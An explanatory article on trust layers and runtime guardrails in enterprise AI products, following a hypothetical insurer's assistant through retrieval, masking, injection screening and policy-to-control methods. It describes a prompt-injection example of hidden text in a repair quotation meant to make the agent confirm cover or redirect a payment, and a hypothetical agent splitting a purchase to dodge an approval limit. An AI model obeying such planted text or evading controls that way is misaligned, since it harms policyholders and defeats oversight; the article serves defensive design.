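# Trust layers in enterprise generative AI products and how they enforce responsible-AI principles

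## What a trust layer is and what happens to a request inside it

A trust layer is the set of controls in a business AI product that sits between the product's users, the company's data and a large language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text. For each request, different controls govern which company records go to the model, screen the text going in and coming out, limit what the system may do on its own, and keep logs. Companies buy or build trust layers because a language model alone cannot reliably determine who is asking, which files that person may read, or what the company has promised its regulator.

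Many firms that sell or use AI publish responsible-AI principles, stated aims such as privacy, safety, accuracy, fairness, transparency or accountability. These principles need controls, which are mechanisms such as permission checks, filters, approval steps and logs that each put part of a principle into effect. Runtime guardrails, which make up most of a trust layer, are controls that allow, block, delay, rewrite or escalate a request, response or action while the system runs. Logs and similar records provide evidence that a control exists and ran, and they show what it did.

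### Where the term came from

The term "trust layer" began as a product name. On 12 June, Salesforce (2023), which sells software for managing customer relationships, announced an "Einstein GPT Trust Layer" as part of its AI Cloud bundle. Salesforce argued that company leaders wanted generative AI, but that worries about invented answers, toxic language, privacy, bias and data governance had created a "trust gap", which the layer would help to fill. In Salesforce's own research, 73% of employees believed that generative AI brought new security risks. Salesforce's central promise was fairly narrow, that the layer would help prevent language models from retaining sensitive customer data.

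The analyst firm Opus Research counted six services in the original product: secure data retrieval, dynamic grounding, toxicity detection, data masking, zero retention and auditing. It thought every supplier of customer-care AI should offer all six, and large vendors now offer many of them.

Salesforce has since dropped "GPT" from the name and uses "Einstein Trust Layer" and "Agentforce Trust Layer" for the same thing (Agentforce is its line of AI agents). *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, a Salesforce training unit, uses both names and defines the layer, in its simplest form, as "a sequence of gateways and retrieval mechanisms".

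### Three parties and an invented insurer

The model provider runs the language model, the vendor sells the product built on it, and the customer is the organisation that deploys the product. One firm can fill two of these roles, as Salesforce does when it hosts its own models.

The split matters most when something goes wrong. In *Trust Layer*, a page for developers that also lists the company's five AI principles, Salesforce explains that under its agreements with model providers such as OpenAI, the providers do not retain customers' data. It also tells customers that they are ultimately responsible for any generated response they share. The customer therefore relies on a contract between two other companies to protect its data, and answers to its own public for the responses it shares.

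A hypothetical insurer sells home and motor policies and receives 100,000 messages a month through a customer-service assistant. It bought the assistant from a vendor, which sends prompts to an outside model provider. Here "customer" means the insurer, and "policyholders" means the people it insures. At first the assistant is a chatbot that looks things up and replies in text. Later the insurer turns it into an agent, an AI system that plans steps and uses tools, and lets it change records such as a home address or the bank account for a claim payment.

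### One message, step by step

A policyholder, Anna Weber, logs in and writes that a pipe has burst in her kitchen. She asks whether her policy covers the floor and whether anyone has looked at her claim. Her message goes through roughly the steps that Salesforce described in an early walkthrough for developers, though other vendors arrange some of them differently.

The process starts with a permission check. Because Anna has logged in, the system can restrict every later step to the records she may read, which are her own policy and claim. Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* describes a retrieval service, Foundry IQ, that can apply this check during the search, using the person's identity and the access lists attached to documents. A mistake here is hard to correct later, because a filter for toxic language would not block a polite paragraph about another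 customer's claim.

Next the system retrieves the policy wording, the claim's status and perhaps a note from the loss adjuster, and adds them to the prompt, the text that goes to the model. Adding company data so that the model can base its answer on it is called grounding. Salesforce distinguishes simple lookups, which fill in fields such as a name from the current record, from "dynamic grounding", in which the layer retrieves data from other sources while it assembles the prompt. The insurer would need both if its adjusters keep their notes in a different system from the policies.

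By now the prompt holds Anna's name, her address and possibly her bank details. Data masking replaces such details with placeholders before the prompt reaches the model. In Salesforce's design, a detection tool finds the personal details and replaces names with PERSON_0, PERSON_1 and so on, in the order it detects them. The layer temporarily stores which placeholder stands for which detail. The model can still write a sensible reply about PERSON_0's kitchen floor. What gets masked depends on the settings. Salesforce turns masking on by default for certain types of data but currently disables it for agents.

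Input screening looks for harmful content and for prompt injection, which is text hidden in a message or document that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. Microsoft distinguishes attacks typed by the user from instructions planted in a document, email or web page. Anna may be honest and still forward a repair quotation that contains a line of white-on-white text telling the assistant to confirm full cover. Salesforce's early design addressed this by adding instructions at the start and end of the prompt to steer the model away from following injected commands and from guessing when the supplied data doesn't contain an answer. These instructions are easy to add, but they only work if the model follows them. A separate detector can stop the request before it reaches the model.

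The order of these steps affects which models see personal data. Salesforce masks first and adds its defensive instructions afterwards, whereas the data-platform company Databricks runs its checks before redacting. Its *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* explains that all the blocking checks run in parallel on the incoming message, and that redaction follows only if every check passes. The checkers are themselves language models, and they receive the message as the user wrote it. Redaction therefore keeps Anna's email address from the model that writes the answer but not from the models that do the checking, and an insurer with this set-up has to be comfortable with that.

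The prompt then leaves through a gateway, a single connection point for several model providers. Salesforce encrypts the prompt in transit. After that, the main protection is zero data retention, a model provider's contractual promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing them. Of the usual trust-layer features, only this one relies on a promise rather than a mechanism, and the vendor's software cannot verify that the provider deletes the text.

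Output screening checks the response when it comes back from the model. Salesforce's early detector scored each response in seven categories, from hate to profanity, and combined them into a safety score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest. The layer sent the scores to the application that made the request and stored them for review, but blocking a bad response took a separate decision by a person or another system. heise online's *Salesforce*, a later news account, describes a stricter process in which the layer restores the masked details only after the response has passed its checks. For models, Microsoft makes customers choose whether a control will "annotate", which attaches a warning to the text, or "annotate and block". A product sheet can list either one as "toxicity detection", so a buyer should ask which of the two a given detector does.

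The layer now replaces the placeholders with the real details, and Anna reads a reply addressed to her by name. The system also writes an audit trail, which records prompts, responses, control decisions and user actions. Salesforce's includes the original prompt, the safety scores, the model's unedited output and what the user did with it. A trail this complete is itself a sensitive database. Audit trails can also have gaps. One Databricks log covers only requests that reached the model, so an auditor counting blocked requests has to check a separate usage record.

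A checker can also break. Databricks blocks the request if a check fails, times out or returns something unreadable, which engineers call failing closed. Each check gets two attempts of up to 15 seconds. For the insurer, this means an outage in the checking model stops the assistant from answering, which is inconvenient for Anna but probably right. The product also has a trial mode that records verdicts without enforcing them, and in that mode the message goes through even if a check fails.

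### When the assistant can change records

When the assistant acts as an agent, it can go through this path several times per message. The model proposes a tool call, such as a change to the payout account, the tool runs, its result goes back into the prompt, and the model proposes the next step. Microsoft therefore checks the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The quotation with the hidden line is a bigger problem here because it could make the agent redirect a payment, whereas it could only make the chatbot produce a wrong sentence.

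Moving from a chatbot to an agent can also remove protection unintentionally. In Microsoft's product, a guardrail assigned to an agent overrides the guardrail on its underlying model. If the insurer spends months tuning the chatbot's filters and then gives the agent a weaker set, only the weaker set runs. Tool calls go unscanned unless someone has added controls for them.

### Two numbers for judging a detector

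Most of the filters along this path are detectors that miss some violations and flag some harmless items. Recall is the share of violations that a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

Invented figures for the insurer show why a vendor should quote both recall and the false positive rate. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's 100,000 monthly messages break some rule. A detector with 90% recall catches 900 of them and misses 100. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless messages. Staff then have 2,880 flagged messages to review, fewer than a third of which break a rule. At two minutes each, the review takes 96 hours a month. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.2% would reduce the false alarms to 198, but with the same detector that usually requires a stricter threshold for flagging, which lowers recall.

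### The same controls under other names

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Databricks sell overlapping sets of these controls, mostly under the name "guardrails". Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls its screening product Bedrock Guardrails. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes six filters, which screen for harmful content, topics the customer has ruled out, exact words, sensitive information, answers that stray from their source, and answers that conflict with a set of logical rules.

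AWS has added products that control what agents do. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that intercepts each request an agent makes to a tool and checks it against written rules, outside the agent's own code. The newest product is Greenlight, which Pogorelec described in December in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default, and it uses mathematical logic to check a policy's rules for conflicts and loopholes before a team approves it.

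Google's equivalent is a screening service called Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's *Protect AI applications with Model Armor*, an application sends each prompt to the service first, and administrators can set minimum filters that every team in the organisation must keep. It also works for applications running in other companies' clouds, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Microsoft is still expanding its range of guardrails. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, listed guardrails with custom rules as a private preview in late November.

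| Vendor | Product names | Main functions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Einstein Trust Layer, also Agentforce Trust Layer | Grounding, masking, toxicity detection, zero-retention agreements, audit trail | Available |
| Microsoft | Foundry guardrails, including Prompt Shields; Foundry IQ | Screening for harmful content, injection and personal data; checks on tool calls; permission-aware retrieval | Agent guardrails in preview (June 2026); custom rules in private preview (November 2026) |
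| Amazon (AWS) | Bedrock Guardrails; Policy in AgentCore; Greenlight | Six content filters; rules for agents' tool calls; logical checking of those rules | Policy generally available (March 2026); Greenlight in preview (December 2026) |
| Google Cloud | Model Armor | Screening of prompts and responses for injection, harmful content and sensitive data | Available |
| Databricks | Unity AI Gateway guardrails | Blocking or redaction of personal data, unsafe content, attempts to bypass safety limits, and invented claims | Beta (May 2026) |

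The products in the table differ in scope. Salesforce's product retrieves company data and includes agreements with model providers. Model Armor covers only the screening in the middle, so an insurer that chose it would still need to arrange permissions and retrieval separately.

Some companies use the term much more broadly. *The AI Trust Layer*, by the data-governance company Collibra, applies it to a company-wide system with a register of every model and agent, shared data definitions, policy enforcement, monitoring and a single trust score. Guardrails are one feature of that system. Collibra, which sells such a system, cites a test at KU Leuven in which the same model answered 92% of questions correctly with governed context and 62% without. The test supports the value of supplying good data, but it is little evidence for the value of the register, the enforcement or the score. Microsoft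 (2026) sells a comparable company-wide product, Agent 365, in which organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May. Here, "trust layer" means only the controls that act on each request.

### What the term leaves out

Model providers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. That safety training changes the model itself, and the customer cannot inspect it or adjust it to enforce a rule such as "never quote a settlement figure before the adjuster has signed". A trust layer works from outside the model and stays in place when the vendor changes models. The distinction is not sharp, because many guardrails are also models. Databricks' checkers, for example, can misjudge a message much as the main model can. Written rules like AgentCore's always produce the same result for the same tool call, but they cover only what someone has managed to express as a rule.

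Ordinary access control, which predates generative AI, determines who may open which record. A claims handler at the insurer may have every right to open Anna's medical report, but the trust layer must still determine whether the report's text may be sent to an outside model provider. Salesforce presents its Trust Layer as one part of a wider security architecture that its agents inherit.

Governance paperwork is the easiest of the three to mistake for a trust layer because policies, risk assessments and committee minutes use the same vocabulary. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) opens with the complaint that written policies "do not translate into working runtime controls". Microsoft proposes an open standard for placing checks at five points in an agent's work: input, model, stored state, tool use and output. The insurer's handbook may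 include a promise to protect policyholders' data, but a log entry showing that the layer replaced Anna's name before sending the prompt to the model is evidence that it protected her data on that occasion.

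## Turning a principle into a control

The log entry about Anna Weber's name exists only because someone decided that "protect policyholders' data" should mean, among other things, that names stay inside the company. The insurer could instead have masked bank details and left names alone, or kept the outside model away from claims altogether. A principle does not determine such choices, and the vendor of a trust layer makes many of them for the buyer. Salesforce and Microsoft have published their principles in enough detail for a buyer to compare them with actual controls.

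### Salesforce's principles beside its trust layer

In February 2023, four months before it announced its trust layer, Salesforce published five guidelines for generative AI. Salesforce's *Generative AI* (2023) lists them as accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability. Later that year, the list had transparency in place of honesty, with a different description. Under honesty, the company had promised to obtain consent for the data it uses to train and evaluate models, and to be open about AI authorship when a chatbot writes to a consumer by itself. Its developer page describes transparency as respecting where data came from and grounding answers in the customer's data where possible. That description may not cover an insurer's requirement that its assistant tell policyholders they are talking to a machine.

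Accuracy is the principle that most clearly matches one of the trust layer's five functions (grounding, data masking, toxicity detection, the audit trail and zero data retention), because Salesforce says the purpose of grounding is accuracy. Grounding gives the model the right policy wording but does not stop the model from misreading it. Salesforce's accuracy principle also covers explanations, sources and a human check of most responses before they go out.

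Safety also has only a partial match, in toxicity detection. Salesforce lists bias alongside toxicity under this principle, but a detector that scores one reply at a time for hate or profanity cannot detect that the assistant gives older policyholders worse answers. In 2023 Salesforce proposed addressing bias through assessments and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods test a model and do not screen Anna's message. Transparency is partly matched by grounding and the audit trail, though the audit trail is for the insurer's administrators and Anna never sees it.

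None of the five functions matches empowerment or sustainability. Empowerment concerns which jobs to automate fully and which to leave to a person with AI support, and a company decides that when it designs the product. Salesforce's internal product framework for such matters covers model safety testing, designs that keep a person in charge, and guidance inside the application. Sustainability concerns the size of models. A gateway could in theory partly support it by sending easy questions to a smaller model.

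Some controls also have no matching principle. Data masking and zero data retention protect privacy, which is not one of the five principles. The closest match is a line under safety, in the 2023 version, about protecting personal information in training data, whereas masking and zero retention protect personal details in everyday prompts. Salesforce probably built the layer to address customers' worries about data leaving the company, and wrote the principles to guide responsible AI development. Whatever the reason, a buyer cannot treat the trust layer as a software implementation of the five principles.

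### How Microsoft breaks a principle down

Microsoft put more steps between the principle and the product. In June 2022 it released version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, a rulebook for its own product teams (Microsoft, 2022). The standard sets 17 goals under six headings (accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness), and 14 of the goals have numbered requirements. As an example, the announcement breaks accountability down into parts such as impact assessments, data governance and human oversight, each with a list of steps that a team must take (Microsoft, 2022).

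For human oversight, a team has to name the people who will operate, oversee and control the system. It then works out what they need in order to know when to override the system, and how they will stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The team builds those features, decides how to test whether the overseers can do their job in realistic conditions, and runs the test on a near-final version. If the system falls short, the team agrees a plan with its reviewers for managing the gap. At the insurer, adding a button marked "escalate to a claims handler" would cover only the building step, partway through this process. Someone would still have to watch handlers use it and check whether they catch bad payouts.

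Microsoft has a fairness requirement for systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in insurance, housing, employment and four other fields. The team responsible for such a system must identify groups at risk of worse outcomes, including groups defined by a combination of factors. It must then set a maximum difference between the rates at which those groups receive the resource, measure the system against that limit, and publish any remaining differences for customers.

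Microsoft gives no figure for that maximum. It concedes that narrowing the difference may appear to hurt performance and that the right trade-off is seldom clear, and it tells the team to consult its lawyer. Microsoft has turned "be fair" into an instruction to choose a number. This is real progress because a team that commits to a limit, such as five percentage points, can fail its own test, which it couldn't do if it had committed only to being "fair". But the team still has to choose the number, which was always the hard part.

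The level of detail varies widely. Under reliability, teams must document how long it would take to turn a feature off everywhere, a figure the insurer should ask its vendor for. The privacy and security goals have no requirements of their own, and each is a single sentence that refers teams to another Microsoft policy. This is unfortunate because trust layers have many privacy controls, and the goals don't show how a large company turns the principle of privacy into a masking rule.

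Microsoft has since replaced version 2. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the rebuilt Standard has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. It also has a new chapter on how the company deploys other companies' AI applications, which is roughly the insurer's position. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds that some core requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular scenarios and can change as risks change. In the year to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products before release. That figure is good evidence that the reviews take place, but only weak evidence of what they changed.

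### From an objective to a control in five steps

Most of Microsoft's requirements cover what people do while they build and maintain a product. Someone designing a trust layer has the narrower problem of working out what software can enforce while a request passes through. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposed a method for this in April. Koch, an independent researcher, argues that nobody can compile frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, directly into guardrails, because they deal with how an organisation manages risk and contain no rules that a machine could run. A company can therefore satisfy such a framework while its agent has no useful runtime controls.

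In Koch's first step, the designer takes a sentence from a standard, a regulation or a company policy and writes down the objective behind it.

In the second step the designer rewrites the objective as a tuple, which is a fixed list of parts. Koch uses seven:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here *a* is the actor (a person, an agent or a sub-agent), *x* is the type of action, *r* is the resource or outside effect that the rule protects, φ is the condition, δ is the decision (allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log), ε is the evidence, and *o* is the accountable owner.

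One example is the rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. The actor is a purchasing agent, the action is creating an order, and the resource is the vendor record. The condition is that the vendor is on the approved list, and the decision is to allow or deny. The evidence is a signed trace of the decision, and the owner is the procurement department. Much of the value of this exercise is in showing a team which parts it cannot fill in, since a team that cannot state the condition does not yet have a rule.

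The third step is to score whether software can enforce the rule at runtime. Koch gives six criteria.

| Criterion | Suits runtime enforcement | Suits it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The control must prevent the harm before the action | People can mostly judge the harm only afterwards |
| Observability | The system can read everything it needs beforehand | Important context is missing or emerges later |
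| Determinacy | Someone can write a crisp rule | The policy needs interpretation or balancing |
| Judgement | The rule needs little social or ethical judgement | Human judgement is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Someone can correct the action later |
| Evidence | Logs show clearly what the control did | The evidence is ambiguous |

Koch calls the criteria heuristic and gives them no weights, so the rubric doesn't settle what to do when the rows conflict. Outside the table, Koch adds the condition that the business can tolerate the interruption. A check that delays every message by a minute fails this condition, even if its rule is clearly defined.

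The fourth step assigns the requirement to one or more layers. The design layer determines which tools, data and credentials the agent has. The runtime layer checks individual actions, and the assurance layer covers audits, monitoring and incident reviews. Koch puts a governance layer above these three to hold thresholds, exceptions and ownership. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. The fifth step names the evidence and owner for each control, because a rule without attributable logs or an owner is hard to audit.

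### The purchasing agent

Koch illustrates the method with an agent that searches vendor catalogues, compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. One company rule requires a person to approve purchases above EUR 5,000 (the amount is Koch's example, and no standard requires it). This rule scores high. The software can read the amount in the draft order before the order is sent, and comparing it with the limit takes no judgement. Once an order has gone to a vendor, withdrawing it may be awkward or expensive. The approval also leaves a record of who asked for it and when the approver gave it.

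The company also wants its ranking of suppliers to be fair, explainable and contestable, but this principle scores low. Koch's reason is that "fair and contestable" is too open-ended to encode safely as a fixed check before each action. Unfairness to a supplier also usually shows only across many rankings. A small vendor may deserve fourth place in one ranking, and it would take a few hundred to show that small vendors nearly always come fourth. Koch therefore relies on the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The evidence is an audit report, a template for explanations and a register of exceptions.

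Koch's other requirements are easier to rate. The approved-vendor rule scores high. The rule that the agent may access only the systems it needs scores high to medium, and is mostly a matter of issuing narrow credentials. The requirement to trace and replay every change the agent makes scores medium to high, because logging happens during the run and review comes afterwards. Good design also makes the runtime checks easier. For example, an approved-vendor check has much less to cover if the agent has only purchasing tools.

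An agent could get around even the EUR 5,000 rule by splitting a laptop purchase of EUR 8,000 into two orders of EUR 4,000, because a check on single orders would pass both. Koch's proposed evaluation criteria would catch this, since they include whether a control takes account of the earlier steps that led to an action and whether the translated rule keeps the meaning of the original objective. But no one has yet run that evaluation. Koch presents a method and a worked example and leaves empirical tests to future work, so it is unknown whether two teams scoring the same requirement would reach the same answer.

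The Agent Control Specification, the open standard that Microsoft proposed in June, is a product version of the tuple. Developers write rules in a policy file outside the agent's code. Microsoft's detailed description has eight points where a check can run (the launch announcement had five), and each check can allow, warn, deny or escalate. In Microsoft's example, an email agent may not write to anyone outside the company. The policy file attaches this rule to the point just before the email tool runs, where the software reads the recipient's address and denies the action if the address is outside the company.

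That covers most of Koch's tuple, though the sample file has no entry for an accountable owner. Microsoft also explains why putting such a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, is not enough. The rule would share a stream of text with users' messages, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's instructions.

### Two requirements at the insurer

Suppose the insurer now lets its agent sort new claims into a fast track and a slower manual review. The insurer requires that policyholders' bank details not reach the outside model provider and that the sorting not disadvantage any group of policyholders.

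| Part of the tuple | Bank details | Fair sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The assistant, acting for a logged-in policyholder | The assistant |
| Action | Sending a prompt to the outside model | Choosing the fast track or manual review |
| Resource | Account numbers in the prompt | Quick payment |
| Condition | The prompt contains an account number | Unclear for any single claim |
| Decision | Rewrite, replacing the number with a placeholder | None at runtime |
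| Evidence | A count of replaced numbers, without the numbers themselves | A quarterly report of fast-track rates by group |
| Owner | Data protection officer | Head of claims |

The bank-details rule scores high on every row of the rubric. The number is in the text before the system sends the prompt, it has a recognisable format, and the insurer cannot take it back once the provider has it. Masking should therefore happen at runtime. Designing the system not to retrieve bank details for a question about a kitchen floor also reduces how much it has to mask.

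But the rule leaves out much of what people mean by privacy. Anna might mention her husband's dialysis, which has no fixed format to detect. The rule also doesn't address what the provider does with the rest of the prompt, or whether the insurer should mine claims messages for marketing.

The condition for the fairness requirement is hard to write because sending one claim to manual review is not unfair in itself. Unfairness would appear in a comparison between groups. Suppose that in one quarter the assistant fast-tracks 900 of 1,500 claims from policyholders under 65 (60%) and 240 of 500 claims from older policyholders (48%), a gap of 12 percentage points. If the insurer had followed Microsoft's approach and set a maximum gap of 5 points, it would fail its own test, even though each of the 2,000 decisions may have looked reasonable.

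The size of the groups matters too. With these numbers, the gap has a margin of error of about 5 points at the usual 95% confidence level, so the true gap is probably between 7 and 17 points. If only 50 of the claims had come from older policyholders, the margin would be about 14 points, and a gap of 12 could easily be chance. For a small group, the insurer may need several quarters of data to tell whether a gap is more than chance, and no runtime check can speed that up.

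The trust layer can still enforce some of the requirement. The insurer can withhold age and nationality from the model that sorts claims, and it can require a claims handler to approve every refusal. Both rules are clear, but neither guarantees a fair result, because a postcode or writing style can stand in for nationality. The gap may also have an innocent explanation. Perhaps older policyholders report more burst pipes, which need an inspection. Microsoft tells its teams to document any factors that justify a remaining difference, but someone has to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

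### Letting a language model do the translation

Working through a whole standard by hand is slow. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called Policy→Tests that uses language models to turn policy documents into machine-readable rules. It splits a document into paragraphs and picks out those likely to contain an obligation or a prohibition. A language model then turns each of these into one or more rules with fixed fields, including whom the rule applies to, the hazard, conditions, exceptions and the requirement. Another model call checks for faults, such as a missing hazard, and a further one makes small repairs. An optional step uses a logic solver to find rules that contradict each other.

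After merging duplicates, the pipeline has a model label each rule as testable or not. A rule is testable if there is an objective way to tell a pass from a failure. The label also records where the evidence would come from, such as inputs and outputs, logs, configuration files or a signed statement. If inputs and outputs are enough evidence, the model writes sample prompts, some harmless and some meant to provoke a violation.

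Datla and colleagues ran the pipeline on documents that included parts of the EU AI Act, parts of the risk framework from NIST (the US standards agency), the privacy rule under HIPAA (the US law on health information), and version 2 of Microsoft's Standard.

| Document | Distinct rules | Testable | Checkable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
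| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, selected parts | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2 | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |
| Published total | 427 | 58.8% | 50 |

The rows do not add up to the published total. The human-annotated set has five documents, but the paper's table omits one, which has 42 rules. By subtraction, about 12 of those rules were testable and five were checkable from inputs and outputs.

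The last column matters most for a trust layer. Of Microsoft's 140 rules, 105 were testable, but a filter that reads messages could check only seven, or 5% of the total. Much of the Standard requires teams to produce documents, such as an impact assessment or an evaluation plan, and an auditor checks those rules by looking for the documents. A filter could check a much larger share of HIPAA's rules, presumably because they deal with particular uses of particular information. Logs and access settings would let a trust layer cover somewhat more than this column suggests. Still, when a vendor says its guardrails "implement" a standard like Microsoft's, they probably cover only a small part of it.

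The labels are not fully certain. Two people annotated each passage independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Datla and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule, 0.76 on whether the rule was testable and 0.64 on which hazard it addressed. A similar measure gave 0.63 for whom the rule applied to. Trained annotators therefore often disagreed about the actor, the first entry in Koch's tuple, even though it looks easy to identify.

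The pipeline was fairly good at finding the right passages, with F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of selected passages that were correct, from 0.75 to 0.84. It was much worse at filling in the fields, where average similarity to the human versions was between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate comparison of two small models, GPT-5-mini scored higher, at 0.39. These figures seem inconsistent with the paper's statement that the generated rules closely match human ones. Stronger models have come out since, so extraction has probably improved, but a better model cannot extract a threshold that the policy doesn't contain.

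The pipeline repeatedly softened or dropped qualifiers and blurred the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". It also mishandled exceptions within exceptions and conditions that appeared elsewhere in the document. Suppose the insurer's policy lets staff discuss a claim with a spouse unless the policyholder has objected. A rule that omitted this exception would look correct to anyone skimming the list, but it would authorise the disclosure that the policyholder had refused.

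However, the pipeline processed Microsoft's Standard in one to three hours for about $6.50, while an experienced annotator would need an estimated 12 to 19 hours. That makes it attractive for a first draft, provided someone who knows the policy then checks every rule against the original.

Datla and colleagues also tested three of the HIPAA rules by adding them to an assistant as checks on its output. The rules were to use health information only for permitted purposes, to keep genetic information out of underwriting, and to disclose payment for marketing. The researchers ran 60 prompts with and without the checks. With the checks, the assistant broke a rule 5% of the time, compared with 34% without them. On the 20 prompts that disguised the request, the rate fell from 58% to 8%.

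The test was small, and a language model did the scoring. It measured only violations, not how many legitimate questions the checks would block, so a guardrail that refused every request would have scored 0%. Still, the result suggests that a few specific rules taken from a law can change what an assistant says, even when people try to get around them.

Microsoft has since released ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns written requirements into test scenarios and scores an agent's behaviour in them. It drafts a list of allowed and forbidden behaviours, which a policy expert can correct before the tool generates tests. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, ASSERT's model judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80–90% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with each other about 90% of the time. Microsoft suggests running the tests, adding controls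 where the agent fails and testing again. It also warns that vague specifications produce vague scenarios, and that nobody should treat the results as a certificate of compliance.

### The objection that principles cannot be coded

Some critics think principles are the wrong place to start, because principles such as fairness are so vague that companies with quite different practices can all endorse them, and they start to conflict once a company makes them specific. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, pointed to at least 84 initiatives that had published high-level statements on AI ethics. Their principles had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics.

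Medicine works with abstract principles, but Mittelstadt argued that it has several things AI development lacks. Doctors share a common aim, owe duties to their patients, and have a long professional history with established norms. They also have proven methods for translating principles into practice, and robust legal and professional accountability. A software team does not gain these by adopting the same four principles.

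The insurer's fairness requirement can conflict with its privacy principle. To compare fast-track rates by ethnic origin, the insurer has to know its policyholders' origins, but a strict reading of the privacy principle would stop it from collecting that information. Microsoft recommends that its teams study how well their data represents different groups while respecting privacy requirements for sensitive data. Microsoft thus acknowledges the conflict but leaves the team to resolve it. Koch's tuple doesn't help resolve it either, because it handles one objective at a time.

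Mittelstadt's complaint about the lack of proven methods also still largely holds. Seven years later, Koch's method has no empirical test, and Policy→Tests has shown an effect only on three rules and 60 prompts.

The best reply to the objection is that a control can enforce part of a principle, as long as the company writes down what the control does not cover and makes someone responsible for it. Koch more or less takes this view, and accepts that fairness and proportionality need judgement, which a fixed rule cannot replace without badly oversimplifying them. The problem arises when a company presents a partial control as enforcing the whole principle. If the insurer masks account numbers and reports "privacy: enforced" to its board, it has misled the board even if the masking works perfectly. It could instead report that it masks account numbers, cannot reliably detect health details in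 free text, and relies on a contract requiring the provider to delete data. The board could then decide whether that was acceptable.

This reply is weak because a team can write down a remainder without having to act on it. Mittelstadt's point about accountability applies here. A head of claims who owns "fair sorting" on paper, but cannot see the quarterly rates or delay a release, does not really own it. Microsoft's Standard partly addresses this problem. When a system misses its criteria for human oversight, the team must work out a plan with named reviewers, the same people whose approval it needed before development could start.

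## Controlling which data reaches the model

Masking account numbers, as the insurer plans to do, protects data already in the prompt. Retrieval happens before masking, so a record the system never fetches doesn't need to be masked. The model receives any data still readable in the prompt, so the last two privacy controls concern who runs the model and what data they keep.

### Retrieving only what the user may read

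When Anna Weber asks about her claim, the search should run with her permissions, not the assistant's. One way to do this is to store a copy of each document's access list in the search index and skip anything she may not open. This is fast, but the copy goes out of date. If a claims handler changes teams on Monday morning and the index refreshes overnight, the assistant will still find the old team's files for them that afternoon. Alternatively, the system can find the best matches first and then check with the source system whether the person may open each one. That check uses current permissions, but it adds a delay and can discard so many matches that little material is left for the model.

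If the assistant has one account that can read every claim, and only its instructions limit it to discussing Anna's, one successful prompt injection could expose any policyholder's file. Open Exam Prep's *9.2 Trusted AI, Security, Data Access, and Permission Implications*, a study guide for Salesforce administrators, warns against treating an agent as a "special superuser" and recommends testing with restricted users, hidden fields and private records.

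A permission check that works correctly will still enforce permissions that were set by mistake. Suppose the insurer's IT department opened a folder of medical reports to all staff during a server move years ago and forgot to close it. Nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. Once the assistant indexes the folder, a handler who asks what the company knows about a claimant's back injury gets the report in seconds, and the check passes because the handler has access. Many companies have relied on files being hard to find, and a good search tool removes that protection. The remedy is to correct the access lists before launch, starting with folders that everyone can open. The insurer can leave such folders out of the index until it has corrected their permissions.

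Agents make it harder to decide whose permissions apply. An agent that sorts claims overnight has no user whose permissions it can borrow, so it needs its own identity with narrow rights. Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, reported such a change in December. When an agent acts for Anna, a safe rule is that both she and the agent must have access to a record. If an agent stores a fact from one handler's session in shared memory, the fact should keep the access list of its source document, or another handler's session may retrieve it.

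### How masking works

Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* describes two ways of detecting data to mask. Pattern-based masking looks for text with a recognisable form, such as the number of digits in a US social security number. Field-based masking, which Salesforce announced with its Spring '25 release, uses labels in the customer database. If the insurer classifies its "payout account" field as confidential, the layer masks whatever that field contains. The label applies only to that field, so if an adjuster types the same number into a note, it is masked only if the pattern detector finds it.

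The table shows an invented prompt for Anna's claim before and after masking.

| Part of the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's message | I'm Anna Weber. A pipe burst at 14 Mill Lane. Does my policy cover the floor? My husband Paul has dialysis at home, so this is urgent. | I'm PERSON_0. A pipe burst at ADDRESS_0. Does my policy cover the floor? My husband PERSON_1 has dialysis at home, so this is urgent. |
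| Claim record | Policyholder: Anna Weber. Payout account: 40124471. | Policyholder: PERSON_0. Payout account: ACCOUNT_0. |
| Adjuster's note | Spoke to Mrs Webber. Pay to the account ending 4471. | Spoke to Mrs Webber. Pay to the account ending 4471. |

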